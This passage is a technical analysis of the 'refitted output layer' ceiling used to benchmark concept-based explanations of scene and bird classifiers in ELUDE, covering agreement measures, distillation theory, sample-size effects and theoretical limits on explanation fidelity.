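| ResNet18, scenes | 365 | Pascal | 10,103 | about 2,020 | 63.7% | 2023 |
| Concept bottleneck model, bird species | 200 | CUB test set | 5,794 | about 1,160 | 89.3% | 2023 |

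The scene groups are broad categories such as "home/hotel" and "forest/field/jungle". In a follow-up, *UFO*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) obtained networks with 2 and 16 outputs by replacing the final layer of the 365-class network and retraining it. The networks in ELUDE were probably made the same way. The bottleneck model in the last row is Koh and colleagues' bird classifier, whose output layer takes 112 concept scores as input, so the refitting uses those scores instead of the 512 features. ELUDE also mentions a ceiling for an ordinary ResNet18 trained on CUB but doesn't give its value.

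The ceilings have no error ranges. The random choice of scoring photographs alone would make the 78.0% and 75.7% uncertain by about 1.3 percentage points either way, and the Pascal and CUB figures by about 2 points. The ceilings are also raw agreement, with no correction for constant guessing. When there are two classes, always guessing the more common class gets at least 50%, so the 97.7% is less impressive than it looks beside the others.

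Ramaswamy and colleagues concede that 78.0% may seem low for 16 classes, but say that a 16-way deep network is very complex and hard to explain. The rest of the table only partly supports this explanation. Going from 2 classes to 16 lowers the ceiling by 19.7 points, but going from 16 to 365 lowers it by only another 2.3, perhaps because the network rarely predicts most of the 365 scenes on ADE20k. The two figures also come from separate publications, whose training settings may have differed.

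For comparison, the paper mentions that NetDissect and Interpretable Basis Decomposition explain only 52.9% and 65.9% of a network's neurons. These figures don't help much, because the share of neurons that match some concept doesn't measure fidelity.

### Scoring an explanation against the ceiling

The ceiling is mainly a benchmark for explanation methods. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend that researchers judge a method against the ceiling for its probe dataset rather than against 100%.

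ELUDE has the numbers for two such comparisons. The explanation that uses only labelled concepts agrees with the indoor-outdoor network on 95.7% of the scoring photographs and with the 16-class network on 46.2%. Dividing by the ceilings gives

95.7 / 97.7 = 98%

46.2 / 78.0 = 59%

By this measure, the concepts account for nearly everything that anyone could explain about the first network with ADE20k, and a little under three fifths of what anyone could explain about the second. The 16-class explanation fails to reproduce the network's prediction for 53.8% of the photographs. Ramaswamy and colleagues attribute 22.0 of these percentage points, the part above the ceiling, to the dataset. Better concepts, or more of them, might recover the other 31.8 points, which lie between the explanation and the ceiling.

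Simple division gives credit for constant guessing. The remedy is the same as for corrected agreement, which is to subtract the constant guess's score, *m*, from both numbers:

share of the ceiling reached = (agreement − *m*) / (ceiling − *m*)

If the 16-class network put 30% of the photographs into its most common group, the result would be 16.2 / 48.0 = 34%, well below the 59% from simple division. For the indoor-outdoor network, an even split between the classes would give 45.7 / 47.7 = 96%, but a 90–10 split would give only 5.7 / 7.7 = 74%. Anyone who reports a share of the ceiling should also report *m*.

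Ramaswamy and colleagues also use the ceiling to decide how many unnamed features ELUDE should add to the concepts in an explanation, since each one makes the explanation harder to read. For the 16-class network, four features bring agreement above 70%, and eight bring it above 75%. The team settles on eight because 75% is already close to the ceiling of 78.0%, which leaves little to gain from adding more.

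### Comparing probe datasets

In *Overlooked Factors*, Ramaswamy and colleagues also use the ceiling to measure how similar a probe dataset is to the training data. The 365-class network has a ceiling of 75.7% on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal, which they take to mean that ADE20k is somewhat more like Places365 than Pascal is, though "still far from fully capturing the distribution". The photographs fit this reading. Pascal's pictures labelled "bedroom" tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, with little of the room visible, while ADE20k's show whole bedrooms. Pascal's pictures of tree farms also have people in them, unlike ADE20k's.

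The gap of 12 points is much too large to come from the choice of scoring photographs, but it could come partly from the size of the datasets. The new layer was fitted to about 6,060 photographs from Pascal and 11,839 from ADE20k, with the same 187,245 numbers to set in each case. A smaller sample would lower the ceiling even if both datasets resembled Places365 equally. Cutting ADE20k down to Pascal's size of 10,103 photographs and refitting would show how much of the gap is due to size, but Ramaswamy and colleagues don't report such a run.

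They offer the bird classifier as a check. Its training photographs and the CUB test photographs come from the same collection, so they expected a high ceiling, and they found one of 89.3%. This fits their reading, but their reading doesn't explain why the new layer still fails to copy the network on 10.7% of the photographs when the datasets hardly differ. Something else must lower the score, and the most likely cause is again the number of photographs. About 3,480 were available for training, or 17 per species.

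The ceiling is therefore a rough measure of similarity, and it is safest for comparing probe datasets of equal size on the same network. But the refitting needs no concept labels, so a researcher could compare several collections of photographs first and then pay annotators to label only the most promising one. Schmalwasser and colleagues measure the difference between two datasets more directly, by training a classifier on the network's features to tell them apart.

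Ramaswamy and colleagues ask researchers to acknowledge that using a dataset other than the model's training set limits the explanation, and to measure by how much. They do not conclude that researchers must label the original training set, and they warn that explanations fitted to it could overfit.

### Newer networks

All five ceilings are for small networks of an older design, and nobody seems to have published one for a newer model. Computing time can hardly be the reason, since Ramaswamy and colleagues needed less than 15 minutes on one graphics card to compute the features for ADE20k and Pascal, and less than two minutes on an ordinary processor for each linear model.

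Some recent work comes close. *AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) explains ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that processes an image as a grid of patches. For each class, AtomEx learns a handful of recurring image regions, such as the wheels of a school bus, and builds a scorecard that gives points when enough of a region is present. Across 20 ImageNet classes, the scorecards reach 98.4% balanced agreement with the network, which is the average of two agreement rates, one for images the network assigns to the class and one for images it doesn't. A more flexible surrogate that uses the same regions reaches 98.9%.

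Here the 98.9% serves as the ceiling, and the scorecard's simplicity lowers its score by only half a point. But the flexible surrogate receives only maps of the regions, so its score doesn't estimate what the network's full set of features would allow. The task is also easier than choosing among 365 scenes, since each scorecard makes a yes-or-no decision and most of the negative images look nothing like the class. When Tredowicz and colleagues test against the five classes that the network's output layer treats as most similar, agreement falls to 67% for beagles and 85% for school buses.

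*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses a reference point more similar to the refitted ceiling. It takes a trained classifier and a large dictionary of features from a sparse autoencoder, and adds these features to an explanation one at a time. After each addition, it fits the classifier's outputs to the chosen features by least squares and computes the share of variance explained. This share rises towards the value for the whole dictionary, which the paper treats as an upper bound and uses to decide when to stop adding features. However, this bound concerns the dictionary rather than the network's own features. *AnyBottle* also computes the share on the same inputs used for the fit, while Ramaswamy and colleagues score on photographs held back from training.

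Accuracy figures for newer networks are easier to find, but they can't be used as a ceiling. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports ImageNet accuracies of 84.5% for a classifier based on DINOv2, a large vision transformer, and 83.1% for a concept bottleneck model built on it. Two models with these accuracies could agree on anywhere from 67.6% to 98.6% of the images.

It is hard to guess whether newer networks would have higher ceilings. ViT-B/16 gives a new output layer 768 features to use, compared with ResNet18's 512, but the layer also has to learn 50% more weights from the same photographs.

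## What the refitted ceiling does and does not bound

Ramaswamy and colleagues call the refitted ceiling a "strict" upper bound, but the output layer they discard would score 100% on any probe dataset because it produced the predictions. In the method section of *ELUDE*, they concede that if they fitted concepts and features together, the network's own linear layer would already minimise the error without the concepts. They avoid this problem by fitting the concepts first and limiting the number of features, but they don't draw the same conclusion about the ceiling.

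For the 365-class network on ADE20k, the 24.3 points missing from the refitted layer's score come from learning, because a linear layer can express the right answer. The same is true of the bird classifier, whose output layer is also linear.

The 2-class and 16-class networks are less clear, because *ELUDE* describes them in two ways. In one passage Ramaswamy and colleagues group the 365 scenes, and in another they refer to a network trained to output one of 16 categories. They more likely retrained the final layer, in which case a linear layer can again reach 100%. If they instead let the 365-class network choose a scene and then looked up its group, a linear layer may not be able to reach 100%.

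Suppose there is one feature, *x*, and three scenes. Beach scores *x*, forest scores −*x* and office always scores 1. The network picks an outdoor scene when *x* is above 1 or below −1. A two-class linear layer can split the line at only one point, so it cannot match the network at both outdoor ends and in the middle. If *x* is spread evenly between −2 and 2, the layer can agree with the network at most 75% of the time. The 16-class ceiling could therefore partly reflect a real limit of linear layers, but a surrogate could avoid that limit by keeping all 365 scores and grouping afterwards.

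### Recovering the layer from logits

Ramaswamy and colleagues fit class labels rather than logits to keep the explanation easy to understand. That makes sense for an explanation, but the ceiling isn't meant to be read, and fitting logits instead would change the result completely.

With 512 weights and a constant, each class has 513 unknown numbers. Every photograph supplies one equation:

*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₅₁₂*a*₅₁₂ + *b* = logit

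With 513 photographs, there are as many equations as unknowns. The equations have exactly one solution if the photographs are affinely independent, meaning that no photograph's feature list is a weighted sum of the others' with weights that add up to one and may be negative. The same 513 photographs work for all 365 classes.

With two features, the logits of three photographs are enough to recover the weights and the constant. The bedroom weights in the earlier two-feature network were 1.5 and −0.5, so photographs with features (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1.2, 1) have bedroom logits of 2.5, 0.5 and 1.3. Each photograph gives one equation. Subtracting the third from the first gives 0.8*w*₁ = 1.2, so *w*₁ = 1.5. Subtracting the second from the first gives *w*₁ − *w*₂ = 2, so *w*₂ = −0.5, and the constant is 0. A layer fitted to the class labels of the first two photographs got the third wrong.

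ADE20k has 11,839 training photographs, about 23 times as many as this calculation needs. If some features never vary in ADE20k, more than one set of weights will fit, but each will give the right logits on photographs where those features have the same values. Ordinary regression on the logits should therefore reach 100% agreement on ADE20k, apart from rounding errors. It should do the same on Pascal or a collection of X-rays, however much they differ from Places365, provided the features vary enough.

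*Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (Phuong and Lampert, 2019) proves a version of this for gradient descent, the usual way of training networks. Knowledge distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher, and refitting an output layer is a small case of it. The proof covers a linear teacher and student with two classes, where the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. If there are at least as many examples as features, a student that starts from zero weights ends up with exactly the teacher's weights.

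With fewer examples, the student learns only the part of the teacher's weights that the data determine. If the only photograph has features (2, 1) and a bedroom logit of 2.5, the student learns weights of 1 and 0.5 (leaving out the constant). It gets this photograph right, but it gives a photograph with features (1, 2) a logit of 2 instead of the teacher's 0.5.

*Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) extends the result to any starting weights. Training moves the student's weights to match the teacher's in directions the data cover and leaves them unchanged in the others. A student that starts from the teacher's weights therefore matches the teacher perfectly whatever the data. Ramaswamy and colleagues reset the layer before training, which made a shortfall possible.

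### What class labels leave open

Class labels contain much less information than logits, so a layer refitted using only the winning classes can still disagree with the network on new photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats an explanation method as a statistical estimator that works from finite data, and considers whether the chosen queries could distinguish between candidate surrogates even in principle.

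*Learning curves for the multi-class teacher-student perceptron* (Cornacchia, Mignacco and colleagues, 2022) calculates how quickly this disagreement shrinks. The teacher is a linear layer with random weights, the inputs are drawn from a normal distribution, and the student is trained only on the winning class. With three classes and a large number of examples per feature, *α*, the disagreement falls in proportion to 1/*α* for the best possible student. For a student trained with a fixed penalty on the size of its weights, it falls only as 1/√*α*, so halving the disagreement takes four times as much data.

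In this setting the disagreement never reaches zero with a finite amount of data, unless the student knows that every teacher weight is either +1 or −1. In that case, with three classes, the best possible student matches the teacher perfectly above 2.45 examples per feature. The weights of a real output layer can take any value, so this exception doesn't apply to the refitting.

A better training method might not help much either. Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons*, found that for two classes, logistic regression with a well-chosen penalty comes extremely close to the lowest possible error. Cornacchia and colleagues found the same for three classes. If this carries over to real features, most of the shortfall in a well-tuned refit comes from the labels.

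These rates also allow a rough check on the comparison between ADE20k and Pascal. The 60% training split gives about 23 photographs per feature for ADE20k and 12 for Pascal. Suppose the two datasets resembled Places365 equally, and ADE20k's shortfall of 24.3 points came entirely from limited data. The slower rate would then give Pascal a shortfall of

24.3 × √(11,839 / 6,062) = 34.0 points

and the faster rate would give 47.5 points. The published shortfall is 36.3, which lies between the two. Sample size alone could therefore account for the whole gap between the two ceilings. This is only a rough estimate, because the theory assumes bell-curve inputs and far more data per class than either dataset has. It does mean that the published ceilings can't show which dataset is more similar.

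### Rare classes and penalties

ADE20k averages 32 training photographs per scene (17 for Pascal), but the network predicts 244 of its scenes no more than 25 times each. A scene with 25 predictions has about 15 photographs for training and 5 for scoring. If a scene never appears among the training predictions, the new layer has no examples to learn it from and will almost certainly miss it in the scoring photographs.

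The rare scenes account for at most 244 × 25 = 6,100 photographs, or 31% of the dataset. That is more than the 24.3-point shortfall, so mistakes on rare scenes could explain all of it. Their actual share is probably smaller, since many of these scenes will have far fewer than 25 predictions. Ramaswamy and colleagues could settle this by publishing agreement separately for common and rare scenes.

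A penalty on the weights makes rare classes even harder to fit, because their few photographs contribute little to the total error and the penalty can outweigh that contribution. For the concept explanations in *ELUDE*, Ramaswamy and colleagues set the penalty ten times as strong for the 16-class network as for the 365-class network. Their description of the refitting doesn't mention a penalty. If they used different strengths there too, the small difference between the 16-class and 365-class ceilings would be hard to interpret.

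### Evidence from distillation

Full-sized networks also fail to copy each other, even when a perfect copy is possible. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained students with the same architecture as their teachers, so the teacher's weights would have made the student a perfect copy. With LeNet-5, a small network for handwritten digits, the student agreed with its teacher on more than 99% of test images once it had enough examples. With ResNet-56 and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, agreement stayed below 80% even after the researchers added many computer-generated images.

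Stanton and colleagues consider two explanations for why a student doesn't match its teacher. The examples may not be enough to determine the right student, which they call a problem of identifiability, or training may fail to find a student that matches the teacher even on those examples. They attribute the mismatch mostly to training. A ResNet-20 student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of its own training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. Agreement reached nearly 100% when they started the student's weights more than a third of the way from random values to the teacher's.

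This second explanation probably doesn't apply to the ceiling. Training a whole network can end in many different poor solutions, but fitting a single linear layer to class labels is a convex problem, so the optimiser can stop too early but can't get stuck in a false minimum. Identifiability is the more likely cause for the refitted layer, because that layer is trained on few photographs and only their winning classes, whereas Stanton and colleagues trained their students on the teacher's full probabilities.

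In an experiment closer to the bird classifier's case, they split the CIFAR-100 training images in half, trained teachers on one half, and trained students on either half or both. Even with fresh images from the same source, the best agreement between student and teacher was about 85%. As with the bird classifier, the copy was imperfect even without a change of dataset.

Stanton and colleagues also show that agreement can exaggerate what a student has learned from its teacher. Two accurate networks must agree on most images, even if neither has seen the other's outputs. When they trained a second student on an unrelated teacher, it often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as the student trained to copy that teacher did. A refitted output layer could likewise score well because its features are good for recognising scenes, even if it captures little that is particular to the network.

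Performance is also a poor guide to fidelity in language models. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between how well student language models performed and how closely they matched their teachers. It measures fidelity by how similar the two models' written answers are, so its scores aren't comparable with rates of agreement on predicted classes.

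### How a concept explanation could beat the ceiling

If the features encode the concepts linearly, the best possible layer fitted to the features must do at least as well as the best possible layer fitted to the concepts. This may not hold when the layers are fitted to a limited number of photographs, because a layer with more weights can overfit more easily and a short list of relevant concepts can make the problem easier to learn.

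Suppose limited data lowers a surrogate's agreement by half a percentage point for every input it has per 100 photographs. Suppose also that, with unlimited data, a layer with 500 features could reach 100% agreement, while an explanation with 10 concepts could reach at most 90%.

| Photographs | 500 features | 10 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% | 89.5% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 89.95% |

With 1,000 photographs, the concepts beat the "ceiling" by 14.5 points. The features overtake them at about 2,450.

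The assumption that features encode concepts linearly is also doubtful. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers to detect concepts from a ResNet18's features. For 32 common concepts in ADE20k, the classifiers ranked a picture with the concept above one without it 92% of the time on average. They did much worse across all the Broden concepts, many of which are rare. The median score was 7.6% on normalised average precision, a stricter measure on which the scene classes scored 37.5%. Some of this is due to a lack of examples, but even the common concepts aren't exact weighted sums of the features. When a person labels a lamp that the features barely encode, the concept explanation is given information that, in the refitted layer, would have to be extracted from the features.

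None of the explanations in *ELUDE* beats its ceiling. For the 16-class network, the concepts score too far below the ceiling to be likely to beat it. For the indoor-outdoor network, six concepts already come within two points of the ceiling, so a slightly better list of concepts or a smaller probe dataset could put them above it. Dividing their score by the ceiling would then give more than 100%.

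### The best possible agreement from concepts

Concepts do have a true upper limit, which extends the earlier calculation for one yes-or-no concept to any number of concepts and classes. Call each combination of present and absent concepts a pattern. A surrogate that sees only concepts must give the same answer for every image with the same pattern. For a pattern *c*, its best choice is the class that the network predicts most often, which is right with probability maxₖ P(*k* | *c*). Averaging over patterns gives

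best possible agreement = Σ P(*c*) · maxₖ P(*k* | *c*)

where P(*c*) is the share of images with that pattern. No function of the concepts can do better on this distribution, however complicated it is. A weighted sum may do worse.

The same reasoning works for a number *f*, such as a logit. The best prediction for a pattern is the average of *f* over its images, written E[*f* | *C*]. The remaining error is the variation of *f* within each pattern. The total variance is the variance within patterns plus the variance between their averages, so

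best possible *R*² = Var(E[*f* | *C*]) / Var(*f*)

Both limits are 100% for the network's own features, because two images with the same features always get the same output. The refitted ceiling differs from both the limit for concepts and the limit for features.

If the only concept is "bed", and a network predicts "bedroom" for 60% of images with a bed and 2% of images without one, the best rule is to predict "bedroom" exactly when there is a bed. If half the images have beds, this rule matches the network on 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 98% = 79% of images. To calculate *R*², *f* is 1 when the network predicts "bedroom" and 0 when it doesn't. *f* averages 0.6 on images with a bed and 0.02 on images without one, so the variance between the two groups is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.58² = 0.084. The total variance is 0.31 × 0.69 = 0.214, so *R*² is 0.084 / 0.214 = 0.39.

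| | Beds in half the images | Beds in 5% of the images |
|---|---|---|
| Network says "bedroom" | 31% | 4.9% |
| Best possible agreement | 79% | 96.1% |
| Agreement of the commonest answer | 69% | 95.1% |
| Corrected best agreement | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Best possible *R*² | 0.39 | 0.34 |

The two columns have the same network and the same link between beds and bedrooms, and differ only in how common beds are. Making beds rarer raises the best possible agreement by 17 points. Almost all of the increase comes from images without beds, where "not bedroom" is an easy answer. On both measures that correct for this, the concept explains slightly less when beds are rare. So the probe dataset does limit what concepts can explain, as Ramaswamy and colleagues believed, but the limit depends on the concepts and how often they occur, and refitting the output layer doesn't measure it.

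This limit is easy to estimate for short explanations. With 8 concepts there are 256 possible patterns, so ADE20k's 11,839 training photographs give an average of 46 per pattern. With the 37 concepts of the bedroom sum there are 137 billion, so many photographs would be the only example of their pattern. Each of these would seem perfectly predictable, and the formula would give an uninformative figure close to 100%.

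Pairs of photographs can be used to get round this problem. Let *s* be the chance that the network gives the same class to a randomly chosen photograph and another with the same pattern. For any one pattern, this chance is the sum of the squared class probabilities, which is at least the square of the largest one, so the best possible agreement is at most √*s*. If matching pairs get the same class 49% of the time, no explanation based on those concepts can agree with the network on more than 70% of such photographs. In the first column of the bed example, *s* is 0.74 and the bound is 86%, compared with a true limit of 79%. The method only covers patterns that occur at least twice. The agreement of any fitted concept explanation on new photographs gives a lower bound, apart from sampling error.

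### Theorems on simplicity and fidelity

Several recent theorems ask more generally whether a simple explanation can match a complex model. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, study a classifier with two classes and a decision tree that imitates it by asking a series of simple yes-or-no questions. They prove that, when the questions come from a sufficiently simple family, there are only three possibilities:

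- For some data distributions, no tree can get arbitrarily close to the classifier.
- Trees can get arbitrarily close on every distribution, but no general rule limits how deep they must be for a given accuracy.
- A tree of one fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every level of accuracy.

For example, suppose the classifier outputs "yes" only for points inside a circle. Questions about horizontal position alone can't reproduce it, because points directly above one another may have different outputs. Questions about which side of a line a point is on can reproduce it if any straight line is allowed, but the tree may need to be deeper when the data lie close to the edge of the circle. If no data fall within a fixed distance of the edge, the same depth is enough for every dataset.

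With a finite list of concepts, the middle case can't occur. If two images have the same concept pattern but the network gives them different classes, no tree can separate them, and on a dataset split equally between those two images, a tree can agree with the network at most 50% of the time. If images with the same pattern always get the same class, a tree that tests every concept once matches the network exactly. Beds appear in both bedrooms and hotel rooms, so real concept lists almost always fall into the first case, and how much agreement they lose depends on the dataset.

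Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, measures a function's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. He proves that any explanation with a shorter program than the model's must differ from the model on at least one input. This guarantee is weak because the difference could be on a single image out of billions, and a probe dataset might not contain that image. Rao also defines the smallest error possible at each level of complexity. That is the quantity we want, but there is no general way to compute it for a trained network.

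Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that a system can't combine a complex environment, good performance, a short explanation and what they call complete faithfulness. By this they mean that the explanation lets a program calculate the system's output probabilities to any precision, which is perfect fidelity rather than faithfulness to the internal computation. Roughly, their inequality is

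average surprise + explanation length ≥ average complexity of the correct outputs

where surprise is how unlikely the system considered the correct output, and complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces the output from the input. The full version has logarithmic terms and a constant.

This matters most for systems with long outputs, such as chatbots and image generators. For a scene classifier, the correct output is one of 365 names, which takes at most 9 bits to specify. The right-hand side of the inequality is therefore tiny, which allows very short explanations. Suzuki and Wang also leave explanations with less than perfect fidelity to future work. Neither their theorem nor Rao's gives a useful number for how much of an image classifier's behaviour a concept explanation can reproduce.

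### Using the ceiling with controls

The refitted ceiling is still a useful benchmark because it shows what a standard method can learn from the network's features, given the same photographs and class labels as the explanation. For the 16-class network, the features do far better than the concepts under these conditions, so they clearly contain useful information that the concept explanation lacks. A single refit can't separate how much of the 22.0 points above the ceiling comes from the labels, the number of photographs, the rare classes, the penalty or the dataset, so it doesn't support Ramaswamy and colleagues' reading that the points are also due to the dataset.

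A few extra runs could.

| Control | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Refit on the same number of Places365 photographs from outside the network's training set | How much of the shortfall remains without a change of dataset |
| Use the same number of photographs for each predicted class in both datasets | Whether rare classes cause the difference |
| Refit on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and more photographs | Whether the score is still rising with more data |
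| Try several penalties and choose one on the tuning photographs | Whether the penalty holds the score down |
| Fit the logits instead of the classes | Whether the features and code are correct, since agreement should be 100% |
| Refit the same features to copy a second, separately trained network | How much of the score reflects general skill at recognising scenes |

The first two controls work best together. If 11,839 Places365 photographs with ADE20k's mix of predicted classes also gave a score of about 76%, the difference between the datasets would explain almost none of the shortfall. If they gave 90%, it would explain about 14 points. Either result would measure how hard it is to relearn this output layer from ADE20k, not how much an explanation loses when used on different data. Bounds from domain adaptation (the study of how errors change between datasets) address that loss more directly.

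## How much of a model labelled concepts explain

On ADE20k, predictions from labelled concepts match those of the 16-group scene network on 46.2% of photographs, compared with 78.0% for a refitted output layer. Ramaswamy and colleagues designed ELUDE to find out what accounts for the difference. It fits the concepts first and then adds a few unnamed features, so the number of unnamed features needed roughly measures what the concepts leave out.

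### The two steps of ELUDE

Write *y* for the class the network predicts, *c* for a photograph's concept labels (1 for present, 0 for absent) and *f* for the network's 512 features. The first step looks for the concept weights *W* that minimise

Σ loss(*y*, *W c*) + λ Σ |*W*|

The first sum runs over the photographs. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the explanation assigns to *y*, the network's class, so it is small when that probability is high. The second sum is the penalty on the size of the weights, and λ sets its strength.

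The second step keeps *W* fixed and minimises

Σ loss(*y*, *W c* + *V U f*)

Here *U* condenses the 512 features into *r* unnamed ones, each a weighted sum of the originals, and *V* turns those into an extra score for every class. The concepts are fitted first because, if both were fitted together, the features could account for everything the concepts explain.

A larger *r* brings the explanation closer to the network but leaves more directions for someone to interpret. To choose it, Ramaswamy and colleagues drop the concepts and find the smallest number of features that can mimic the network alone. Then they subtract the number of concepts with nonzero weights:

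*r* ≈ features needed alone − concepts used

In practice, they look for a power of two near the result. For the 16-group network, the rule gives 32 − 29 = 3, but they choose eight, where agreement levels off. They suggest the 29 concepts may not cover all 16 groups.

Under the rule, each concept replaces one feature, which seems arbitrary. The 32 is also odd, because an output layer for 16 groups computes 16 weighted sums of the features, and 16 well-chosen features can always reproduce it. Even 15 would be enough, since only the differences between scores matter. The extra features probably just made training easier. With 15 in place of 32, the rule would give −14. The eight unnamed features should also be compared with 15 rather than 512, which makes the reduction much smaller.

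### From two groups to 365 scenes

For the indoor-outdoor network, an explanation using six concepts agrees with the network on 95.7% of photographs. Sky (2.14), tree (1.44) and building (0.87) count towards outdoors, while floor (1.59), wall (1.32) and ceiling (0.61) count towards indoors. Leaving aside any constant, a room with visible floor, walls and ceiling scores −3.52. If a window shows sky and a tree, the score rises to +0.06 and the explanation's answer changes to outdoors. Such rooms may account for some of the 4.3% of photographs where the two disagree.

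With 16 groups, the results vary widely from group to group. For the photographs the network puts in each group, the table gives the share that the explanation puts in the same group. It also lists the concepts with the largest weights, positive or negative.

| Scene group | Main concepts | Share matched |
|---|---|---|
| Home/hotel | bed, sky, sink, person, tree | 99.0% |
| Commercial buildings/towns | building, skyscraper, wall, floor, sidewalk | 93.5% |
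| Water/ice/snow | wall, building, floor, mountain, road | 60.6% |
| Forest/field/jungle | wall, floor, building, tree, road | 40.2% |
| Workplace | sky, tree, bed, building | 14.2% |
| Shopping/dining | sky, shelf, person, tree, windowpane | 12.4% |
| Cultural/historical | floor, building, car, ceiling, grass | 6.5% |
| Cabins/gardens/farms | floor, tree, plant, house, ceiling | 4.7% |
| Outdoor transport | floor, wall, car, road, building | 3.2% |
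| Indoor transport | sky, tree, seat | 0% |
| Indoor sports/leisure | sky | 0% |
| Indoor cultural | sky, tree | 0% |
| Mountains/desert/sky | wall, mountain, building | 0% |
| Outdoor man-made | floor, wall | 0% |
| Outdoor fields/parks | wall, floor | 0% |
| Industrial/construction | floor, wall | 0% |

Hardly any of these groups score close to the overall figure of 46.2%, and the unweighted average across groups is 20.9%. The 99.0% for homes and hotels may overstate the explanation's accuracy, because it ignores any museums and gyms that the explanation misclassifies as homes. A rule that always predicted "home/hotel" would score 100% on that row.

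The explanation works poorly for indoor sports because it gives weight to only one concept, sky, which lowers the score. Every photograph without sky therefore gets the same score for indoor sports, whether it shows a bowling alley or a bathroom.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the results are uneven because ADE20k has more photographs of some groups, such as homes and hotels, and lacks relevant concepts for others. Their penalty probably makes the results more uneven. They set it near the point where extra concepts stopped adding much to overall agreement, and describing a rare group well raises overall agreement only slightly. Only 29 of the 112 available concepts kept any weight, so the 46.2% is the score of a fairly short explanation. Using all 112 might well give a higher score.

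The explanation of the 365-scene network uses a longer list of 660 concepts. Even so, it never predicts 46 of the 121 scenes that the network predicts more than 25 times, including berth and arcade. It matches more than 80% of the network's predictions for only eight of the 121, such as bedroom, kitchen and highway. Agreement with the network passes 65% with 32 unnamed features and 70% with 64.

Some of the unnamed features seem nameable. When the explanation of the 16-group network includes four unnamed features, the photographs that score highest on one of them show castle-like buildings. When it includes eight, Ramaswamy and colleagues recognise shop windows and golf courses. They propose labelling these concepts and adding them to the vocabulary, which would leave fewer features to interpret.

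However, the fit doesn't determine the individual features. If *U* mixes two of them and *V* reverses the mixing, every score stays the same, just as reversing a rotation preserved the output in Bau and colleagues' experiment. Another training run could produce eight features that fit equally well but resemble nothing recognisable.

### The remainder in Interpretable Basis Decomposition

Zhou and colleagues also end up with a part they can't name, but they find it by splitting the network's own weights. For each class they write

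*w*ₖ = *s*₁*q*₁ + … + *s*ₙ*q*ₙ + remainder

where each *q* is a concept's direction in feature space and each *s* is a positive number. They add concepts one at a time, always choosing the one that leaves the shortest remainder. Multiplying both sides by a photograph's features splits its class score in the same way. For one picture of a topiary garden, "hedge" contributes 21.0% of the score, "palm" 7.6%, "tail" 6.6% and "sheep" 4.5%, while the remainder contributes 46.0%. The tail and the sheep presumably come from hedges cut into the shape of animals.

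The decomposition reproduces every logit exactly when the remainder is included, so its agreement with the network is 100% whatever the concepts are. The size of the remainder is more informative. It averages 65.9% for a ResNet50 scene classifier and 660 concepts, which Zhou and colleagues take to mean that the concepts miss most of the network's behaviour. *ELUDE* mistakenly quotes this figure as the share that Zhou and colleagues' method explains.

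The concepts may explain more of *w*ₖ than the figure of 0.659 suggests. Zhou and colleagues call it a magnitude without defining it further. If they mean the remainder's length relative to that of *w*ₖ, the remainder accounts for 0.659² = 43% of the squared length and the concepts for 57%, because the two parts are at right angles.

Zhou and colleagues' restrictions also enlarge the remainder. Since every *s* must be positive, they can't subtract a concept that counts against a class, as the coffee table did for bedrooms, so its effect goes into the remainder even though the concept has a name. ELUDE allows negative weights. Its remainder is also easier to inspect, because all the classes share the same unnamed features, whereas Zhou and colleagues have a separate remainder for each class. But ELUDE has to learn its remainder from the probe photographs and may learn it badly, while Zhou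 and colleagues get theirs by subtraction.

### Missing concepts

One obvious reason for the low scores is that the vocabulary lacks the concepts that matter. For the 16-group network, Ramaswamy and colleagues kept only objects and parts that appear in at least 150 training photographs, about 1.3% of the total. This rule favours walls, floors, trees and other things found in many kinds of scene. An altar or a bowling lane would narrow down the kind of scene far more, but few photographs show one.

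A concept needed only ten examples to be on the longer list of 660, but the explanation still missed 46 common scenes altogether. The penalty may again be part of the reason, because a concept with ten examples can improve the fit on only a few photographs, and the penalty will often outweigh that improvement. An explanation can therefore leave out the right concept even when it is in the vocabulary.

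### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

An explanation that lists "bed" as evidence for "bedroom" suggests that the network detects the bed and then infers the room. *Overlooked Factors* argues that this is doubtful if beds are harder to detect than bedrooms. The median scores from the paper's linear concept classifiers suggest that such cases are common, at 7.6% for the Broden concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. The gap is wider for CUB, with 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the bird species.

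The scores are normalised average precision. Precision is the share of a classifier's "yes" answers that are right, averaged here over stricter and looser cut-offs. Normalising means calculating it as if every concept were equally common:

precision = *tb* / (*tb* + *u*(1 − *b*))

where *t* is the share of photographs with the concept that the classifier finds, *u* is the share of the others that it wrongly accepts, and *b* is the assumed frequency. Ramaswamy and colleagues set *b* to 1/365 for scenes. A classifier that finds 80% of the beds and wrongly accepts 5% of the other photographs then has a precision of only 4.2%. If half the photographs had beds, the same classifier would reach 94%.

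Features that score low on this measure may therefore still contain information about the concepts. Zhou and colleagues trained detectors for 660 Broden concepts on the features of a ResNet18 and reported a mean average precision of 78.4%. They looked for concepts at positions within a photograph rather than in the whole photograph, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the difference shows how much the score depends on the test.

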